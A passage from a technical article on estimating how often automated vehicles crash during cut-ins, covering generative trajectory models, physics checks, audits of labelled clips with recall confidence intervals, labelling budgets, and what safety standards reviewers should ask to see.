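The follow-up adds a neural network that learns from the surrogates which cases are alike. The researchers tested it on three simulated vehicles and repeated each test 1,000 times. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true crash rate.

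| True crash rate per cut-in | 5 tests | 10 tests | 20 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.297% | 24% | 20% | 13% |
| 0.142% | 42% | 27% | 14% |
| 0.066% | 35% | 31% | 23% |

This is impressive for so few tests. A tester who drew 20 cut-ins at their natural frequency would have a 94% chance of seeing no crash, even with the first vehicle. But some runs were less accurate than the averages. In the worst 1% of runs with 20 tests, the error was at least 31% for the first vehicle and 52% for the second.

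Li and colleagues' method can also guarantee a maximum error, but only for vehicles that behave like a blend of the surrogates. The surrogates and the three test vehicles all used the same car-following formula with different settings. A real vehicle that brakes late because its camera stopped detecting a motorcycle would not behave like any of them. The method also takes its weights from exposure data, so it can't correct for missing labels.

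### Generators that learn from recordings

Range and range rate don't describe how a car moves during a lane change, but a learned generator can produce the whole path. The Volvo group's 2020 paper, *A Deep Learning Framework for Generation and Analysis of Driving Scenario Trajectories*, used generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network generates trajectories and another classifies them as real or generated. Training the two against each other improves both. Cut-ins in the real data lasted 3 to 7 seconds, so the group had to adapt the networks to produce trajectories of different lengths.

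The paper scores a generator on matching, the average distance from each generated trajectory to the nearest real one, and on coverage, the share of real trajectories that are the nearest match for at least one generated trajectory. A generator that copied one of 100 real cut-ins 400 times would score perfectly on matching but only 1% on coverage. Both measures reward similarity to the recordings, so a realistic cut-in with a smaller gap than any on record would make the matching score worse.

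An expert wrote the rules that selected the cut-ins for training. To save labour, the paper suggests grouping the trajectories automatically and having people check the video only where the groups and the rules disagree. The checkers would then miss any mistakes that the groups and the rules share.

In October 2026, Mammen and colleagues tested whether generated manoeuvres obey the laws of physics. They trained a variational autoencoder on 1,735 hours of German motorway driving, labelled by rules and a classifier. The autoencoder compresses each manoeuvre into ten numbers, one of which represents its type, and can generate a new manoeuvre from a new set of numbers.

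They then checked each path against physical limits. Total acceleration had to stay within 0.8 g, roughly the limit of tyre grip on dry asphalt. Sideways acceleration was limited to 3 m/s², and sideways jerk, the rate at which that acceleration changes, to 5 m/s³. The text lists only these three limits, but the overall pass rates make sense only if they also include the limits on forward acceleration and sideways speed that appear in the results.

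| Manoeuvre | Recorded paths that pass | Generated paths that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-in to the left | 95.9% | 90.8% |
| Cut-in to the right | 85.3% | 89.6% |
| Cut-through to the left | 84.3% | 74.5% |
| Cut-through to the right | 76.7% | 78.5% |

Generated cut-outs passed at least as often as recorded ones. Cut-throughs to the left did worst, mostly because of jerk, and Mammen and colleagues attribute this partly to the small number of training examples. If they are right, a generator is least reliable for the manoeuvres a team most needs it to supply. The evidence is mixed, though, because cut-throughs to the right did well.

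Generated cut-ins to the right passed more often than real ones, mainly because fewer of them broke the limit on forward acceleration. A higher pass rate is not necessarily better, because a generator that smooths out hard braking removes some of the behaviour that a safety test needs.

Some of the extremes in the recordings may not be real, however. Almost 7% of recorded cut-ins to the right exceeded 0.8 g, more than the 6 m/s² that Regulation 157 assumes for emergency braking. So many ordinary lane changes probably did not come close to a skid. Mammen and colleagues mention aggressive driving, but jitter in the tracks seems a more likely explanation, since calculating accelerations amplifies it. If so, the generator is learning from measurement errors.

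The generated paths also don't include the distance to the ego vehicle. They contain only the other vehicle's speed and sideways position over time, so before calculating TTC, an engineer has to place an ego vehicle behind it at a distance taken from recordings or guessed.

It is also hard to request a particular cut-in. One of the ten numbers mostly controls speed and another the final position in the lane, but doubling a change to either does not double its effect. No single number controls how long the lane change takes.

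Mammen and colleagues also tried simple versions of three other generators. Only 5% to 13% of the paths from an adversarial network passed, depending on the manoeuvre. They had trained these models lightly and warn against treating the results as a benchmark. The comparison still suggests that realism scores can mislead. On another dataset, exiD, the adversarial network beat a transformer on a common score that compares overall distributions of speed and acceleration, yet both had pass rates about 86 percentage points below that of the recorded paths.

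Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 31 studies of scenario generation in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* and found no standard way to evaluate the results. A supplier's claim that its generated cut-ins are realistic therefore means little unless the supplier names the test it used.

### Filling the gaps with experts and crash records

Many tests don't need exposure data. The collision duty in Regulation 157 applies no matter how rare a cut-in is, so an engineer can test it without any recordings. Experts can also include cases that sensors tend to miss, such as a car emerging from the blind spot. Simulation reduces the need for labels in this kind of pass-or-fail testing.

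An expert's list of test cases can't give a crash rate. If a vehicle fails 5 of the 100 cases on the list, it might crash in one cut-in in 100 or one in a million, depending on how often those five cases occur. Zhao and colleagues make a similar objection to worst-case searches, which expose weaknesses but don't account for how likely the situations are. They also point out that manufacturers can tune a vehicle to do well on a fixed list.

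*TeraSim* (2025) simulates all the surrounding traffic instead of using a fixed list of scenarios. It estimates that Autoware, an open-source driving system, crashes once every 240 miles, over 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. Autoware received perfect information about its surroundings in these tests, so the estimate leaves out the effect of errors in detecting other vehicles. A simulation like this can produce a crash rate only because its traffic model already contains an estimate of how often and how closely drivers cut in.

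Crash records are cheap to obtain and contain the events that ordinary recordings lack. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) combines them with normal driving data to generate risky situations. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes CrashSim, which looks up real crashes that fit the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated drivers. The paper argues that both the lead-up to each crash and the overall mix of crash types should be realistic.

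A crash record doesn't show how many similar cut-ins ended harmlessly, so it can't give the chance of a crash in a given case. It also reflects a human driver's reactions. An automated vehicle might avoid that crash but have others that a human would avoid. The measurements in crash records can also be incomplete, as Shams El Din found.

Crash totals can still be used to check a simulation. Zhao and colleagues cite 240,000 to 610,000 reported lane-change crashes a year in the United States, where people drove 2.99 trillion miles in 2013, or very roughly one crash every 5 to 12 million miles. If simulated human drivers crash ten times as often, either the exposure figures or the driver model must be wrong. The totals can't show which, because halving the exposure of every dangerous case and doubling its chance of a crash gives the same rate.

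## Auditing the labelled set and planning the budget

When a program does part of the labelling, it accepts some clips without a cut-in and rejects some with one. An audit estimates how often each error occurs by having people watch a random sample of the accepted clips and another of the rejected ones.

### Sampling accepted and rejected clips

Suppose a program sorts 51,000 clips of 20 seconds each, about 283 hours of recording. It flags 1,000 as containing a cut-in and rejects the other 50,000. People watch 200 random flagged clips and find a cut-in in 160 of them. Precision is therefore about 80%, give or take five points, so about 800 of the 1,000 flagged clips contain a cut-in.

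People also watch 2,000 random rejected clips and find four cut-ins. Each clip in this sample stands for 25 rejected clips, so the program missed about 4 × 25 = 100 cut-ins. The estimated recall is

800 / (800 + 100) = 0.89.

But four is a small count. The exact 95% Poisson interval for the expected count is 1.1 to 10.2, which means 27 to 256 missed cut-ins and a recall between 76% and 97%. The uncertainty in precision matters much less, because recall would change by less than a percentage point if the flagged clips contained 750 or 850 cut-ins instead of 800. Any extra hours should therefore go to the rejected clips.

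*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) compares ways of calculating this range for document searches, such as those in lawsuits. The usual normal approximation often did badly, partly because it assumes the range is symmetrical. Webber recommends generating thousands of plausible totals for the accepted and rejected items, calculating recall for each pair, and taking the middle 95% of the results. For the cut-in example, this gives a recall of about 77% to 96%.

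Webber also warns that people who evaluate their own search have a reason to keep the sample small. If the team in the example watched only 100 rejected clips, it would have an 82% chance of finding no cut-ins, and would then estimate recall at 100%. But by the 3/n rule, the program could still have missed as many as 1,500 cut-ins, which would put recall as low as 35%. Readers therefore need to know how many rejected clips the team watched to judge its recall estimate.

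Sometimes a team only needs to show that its labels meet a target. *SemReuse* (2026), a paper on answering database queries written in ordinary language, gives sample sizes for this. If m random accepted items contain no errors, precision is above ρ with confidence 1 − δ, provided that

m ≥ ln δ / ln ρ.

For 95% precision at 95% confidence, that is 59 clips without a false alarm, whether the program accepted 1,000 clips or 100,000.

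For recall of at least t, the program may miss at most (1 − t)/t cut-ins for each one it found. With 800 found and a target of 90%, it may miss at most 88. Showing this requires checking about 1,700 rejected clips and finding no cut-ins. The program in the example would almost certainly fail, because a sample that size would contain about three. *SemReuse* then checks the rejected items in an order fixed beforehand, such as from highest score to lowest, until it reaches the target or has checked them all.

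This assumes that the auditors notice every cut-in, which is hard when only one rejected clip in 500 contains one. If the 2,000 clips held five cut-ins and the auditors overlooked one, the program missed 125 and its recall is 86%. Having two auditors check the clips independently reduces this problem. Mixing accepted and rejected clips also helps, because the auditors then see cut-ins more often and can't tell what the program decided.

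### Correcting the count

The audit also corrects the number of cut-ins:

true count = flagged × precision / recall = 1,000 × 0.80 / 0.889 = 900.

The exposure estimate depends on which count the team uses:

| Count | Cut-ins | Per hour |
|---|---|---|
| All flagged clips | 1,000 | 3.5 |
| Flagged clips that contain a cut-in | 800 | 2.8 |
| Corrected for misses as well | 900 | 3.2 |

Removing the false alarms without correcting for misses leaves the rate 11% too low. The raw count is 11% too high, and would be higher still if the misses didn't partly offset the false alarms. Because recall is uncertain, the corrected rate could be anywhere from 2.9 to 3.7 an hour.

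A team can't safely reuse the correction on different roads. Suppose it runs the same program on 283 hours of quieter driving with 450 cut-ins. If recall stays the same, the program finds 400 of them, but it may still raise about 200 false alarms. Applying the old correction to the 600 flagged clips would give an estimate of 540 cut-ins, 20% too many. Precision depends on how common cut-ins are, so each new kind of driving needs its own sample of flagged clips.

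A wrong count can also affect which cut-ins a manufacturer has to consider. De Gelder and Op den Camp base the limit of what is reasonably foreseeable on how often cut-ins beyond it occur. If the chosen rate is once in 10 hours, about 28 cut-ins in 283 hours should lie beyond the limit. If the team sets the limit using only the cut-ins its program found, and 28 of the 100 missed ones also lie beyond it, drivers would meet such cut-ins once in five hours, twice as often as intended.

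The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026), for example, evaluates only events that are both foreseeable and preventable. Under such guidance, a limit in the wrong place would leave out cut-ins that the vehicle should be able to handle.

### A separate recall figure for critical cut-ins

The 89% recall for all cut-ins is a poor guide to recall for critical ones. Suppose "critical" means a time to collision (TTC) below 4 s at the crossing. People check every flagged clip with a TTC that low and confirm 20 critical cut-ins. One of the four missed cut-ins in the audit is also critical, which suggests that the program missed about 25 critical cut-ins in total. Recall for critical cut-ins is then 20/45, or 44%. But because this estimate relies on a single missed cut-in, the true recall could be anywhere from 13% to 97%.

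Stratified sampling gets more information from the same number of clips. The team divides the rejected clips into groups, called strata, and watches a larger share of the clips in strata likely to contain a critical cut-in. One such stratum could hold clips in which the ego vehicle braked hard or a new track appeared within 20 m.

| Rejected clips | Total | Watched | Critical cut-ins found | Estimated number missed |
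|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a danger sign | 2,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 20 |
| Without one | 48,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated number of critical cut-ins in each stratum is the stratum's size multiplied by the share of watched clips that contain one. Based on these estimates, the program found 20 of 40 critical cut-ins, a recall of 50%. At the lower end of the 95% range for the first stratum, the program missed 13 critical cut-ins there, so its recall is at most about 61% even if it missed none elsewhere. A simple random sample would need about 25,000 rejected clips to find ten critical cut-ins.

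If a reviewer finds no critical cut-ins in 1,000 clips from the second stratum, there could still be up to 144 among the 48,000. Showing that there are fewer than ten would take about 12,400 clips, or just over 100 hours of viewing for one person. A small stratified sample can therefore show that a program is bad at finding critical cut-ins, but showing that it is good at finding them still takes many hours of viewing.

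*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes the same method for estimating how many harmful comments a platform has missed. A classifier divides the comments into strata, but people make the final decision on whether a comment is harmful, so a poor classifier makes the estimate less precise without biasing it.

The choice of strata may matter more for cut-ins than for comments. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) forms strata from the classifier's output alone, but a cut-in detector has no useful output for a vehicle that the sensors never detected. Such sensor failures caused all three misses in de Gelder and colleagues' test. The ego vehicle's braking is a better basis for strata because it doesn't depend on the other vehicle's track.

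Recall is also safer than F1 for comparing critical cut-ins with ordinary ones, because F1 changes with how common each kind is. In *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026), which tests programs that match related companies, a program that always answers yes gets an F1 of 98.6 out of 100 in one group and 18.5 in another.

### Four plans for 500 hours

Suppose a team has 500 hours of recording with usable automatic tracks. At the Dutch rate, these 90,000 clips would contain 2,350 cut-ins. The comparison below uses the earlier cost model, with two readers per clip at $20 an hour, and adds engineers at an assumed $60 an hour. It leaves out computing costs. The three plans that use a program include an audit of 2,000 rejected clips, which takes 34 hours.

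| | Watch everything | Rules and review | Active learning and review | Language-model search and review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed recall | 98% | 90% | 90% | 77% |
| Assumed precision before review | Not applicable | 80% | 90% | 8% |
| Clips watched | 90,000 | 4,600 | 4,900 | 24,000 |
| Labellers' hours | 1,900 | 430 | 430 | 710 |
| Engineers' hours (assumed) | 0 | 80 | 120 | 40 |
| Total cost | $38,000 | $13,300 | $15,800 | $16,600 |
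| Cut-ins found | 2,300 | 2,120 | 2,120 | 1,810 |
| Cost per cut-in found | $17 | $6.30 | $7.50 | $9.20 |
| What stays unknown | Cut-ins that both readers overlooked | How many critical cut-ins the sensors lost | Which cut-ins the classifier confidently rejected, and how it does on later recordings | Whether the program fits the definition in unusual cases |

Using rules and then reviewing the flagged clips takes about a third as much time as watching everything and finds 92% as many cut-ins. Active learning has no advantage here, even with the assumed F1 of 0.90, which is close to one of the better Volvo results. It removes some false alarms, but viewing flagged clips takes only 44 of the 430 hours in the rules plan, and labelling 500 extra clips to train the classifier uses up the time saved. Active learning would make more sense for a manoeuvre that nobody can describe well in rules.

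The language-model column is deliberately pessimistic. It sets both sensitivity and specificity to 77%, the best timestamp balanced accuracy in the 2026 Argoverse challenge. If a program written for cut-ins matched the hand-written rules, this plan would be the cheapest of the four, at about $10,900.

The program should search the tracks rather than rely on a few video frames, at least with small models. *DriveDNA* tested Qwen3-VL-4B, a small vision-language model, on four frames of each manoeuvre, and the model recognised only 1% of the lane changes.

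Timing the cut-ins takes about 176 hours under the rules plan, four times as long as viewing the clips. If a program calculated the times from the tracks and people checked a random tenth, the team would save about $3,200. That is about as much as it saves by choosing rules over the language-model search under the pessimistic estimate. Calculating the times this way would work only if the tracks are accurate enough, which the random tenth would help to show.

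Some of the money saved is worth spending on a larger audit. If the team audits 2,000 rejected clips, it would expect to find about five missed cut-ins, which would put recall between 81% and 97%. Auditing another 15,000 clips would cost about $5,100 and narrow the range to 87–92%. The total would be $18,400, less than half the cost of watching everything.

None of the plans can measure recall for near-collisions, because even if one cut-in in 1,000 were a near-collision, 500 hours would contain only two or three.

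### What a safety reviewer should ask to see

The safety case needs to record how the team made the labels as well as the final numbers. According to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026), the new UN regulation on automated driving requires structured evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Three technical documents of differing scope give a better idea of what that evidence could include for labelled data.

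| Document | What it covers | Relevance to labelled cut-ins |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 34502 | Scenario-based safety evaluation on limited-access highways | Guidance on whether there is enough traffic data to set parameter ranges |
| UL 4600 | The safety case for vehicles that drive without human supervision | Effects of inaccurate, incomplete or biased data, and whether tools are fit for use |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in safety-related vehicle functions | Analysing, checking and maintaining datasets |

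A reviewer should first check which definition of "critical" the labelling instruction uses, and which version of it, because the same word can cover different events. *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (ISO 34502, 2022) calls a scenario critical if it includes at least one factor that makes harm more likely or more severe. That is much broader than a TTC below 4 s. A manufacturer could follow the standard and still report a count of critical cut-ins that can't be compared with another manufacturer's.

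Each label also needs a record of which version of the labelling instructions applied to it. Saeeda and colleagues report that carmakers and suppliers typically keep labelling requirements under version control, but their interviewees also described missing version control and informal changes mid-project. A reviewer should therefore ask for a few labels from different months and check which version each one followed.

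A useful record might show who or what made each label. For the car in the motorway example, it might show that version 12 of the rules flagged the clip, two named readers confirmed the cut-in, a program calculated the crossing time, and nobody checked that time by hand. If someone later finds a fault in version 12, the team can use these records to identify the affected labels.

The scope of UL 4600 includes data management and tool qualification, which means showing that a tool is fit for its purpose (UL, 2023). A program that filters out clips before people see them is an obvious candidate for qualification, but the standard does not set a minimum recall. According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, the standard defines no pass-or-fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk, so the manufacturer has to argue that its own figures are good enough.

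The reviewer needs the list of clips sampled for the audit, a description of how the team drew them, and each reader's original answer, including "unsure". A summary such as "recall 89%" can't show whether the team sampled every road type or only the easiest recordings.

*DriveDNA* sets a good example by publishing its rules, the rejected lane changes, and the raw answers from its check of the driving-style labels. It also has two gaps of the kind a reviewer should look for. The rules produced 37,287 possible lane changes, but the annotators could watch only 36,488, leaving 799 unchecked. The audit gives precision for all six manoeuvres but recall for none, so it would support only half of the correction to an exposure estimate.

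ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), has separate parts on verifying, validating and maintaining datasets. It applies to AI in the vehicle itself, so it clearly covers cut-ins used to train or test the vehicle's perception software, but it may not cover a set used only to estimate exposure. The same checks make sense for both, since an error in the exposure estimate can also undermine the safety case.

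*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) works through the specification for a program that recognises road signs. The team in the example trains its labellers and checks a random sample of their boxes. A team labelling cut-ins would similarly check a sample of accepted clips, but it would also need to check a sample of rejected clips.

The specification also requires a link from each data requirement to a safety requirement. For cut-ins, for example, a crossing time labelled 0.1 s early makes TTC 0.1 s too long at a steady closing speed. If the safety argument requires TTC to be accurate to within 0.1 s, the labelling instruction must require crossing times at least that accurate, and the audit must check them.

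In Hawkins's example, people who did not develop the program create the data for its final test. The audit above shows why. If the team changes the rules until they catch the four missed cut-ins, the program's estimated recall on the same 2,000 clips rises to 100%, even if the new rules still miss half of the other 96. The team needs a fresh random sample to estimate the new rules' recall.

The team should also split the data by drive, not by clip. Neighbouring clips share the same road, weather and sensor faults, so a program tuned on one is likely to do unusually well on the next. A reviewer can check the split by comparing the drive numbers in the two sets, and can also ask when the team last changed the rules. If they changed after the audit, the recall figure applies to an older version of the program.
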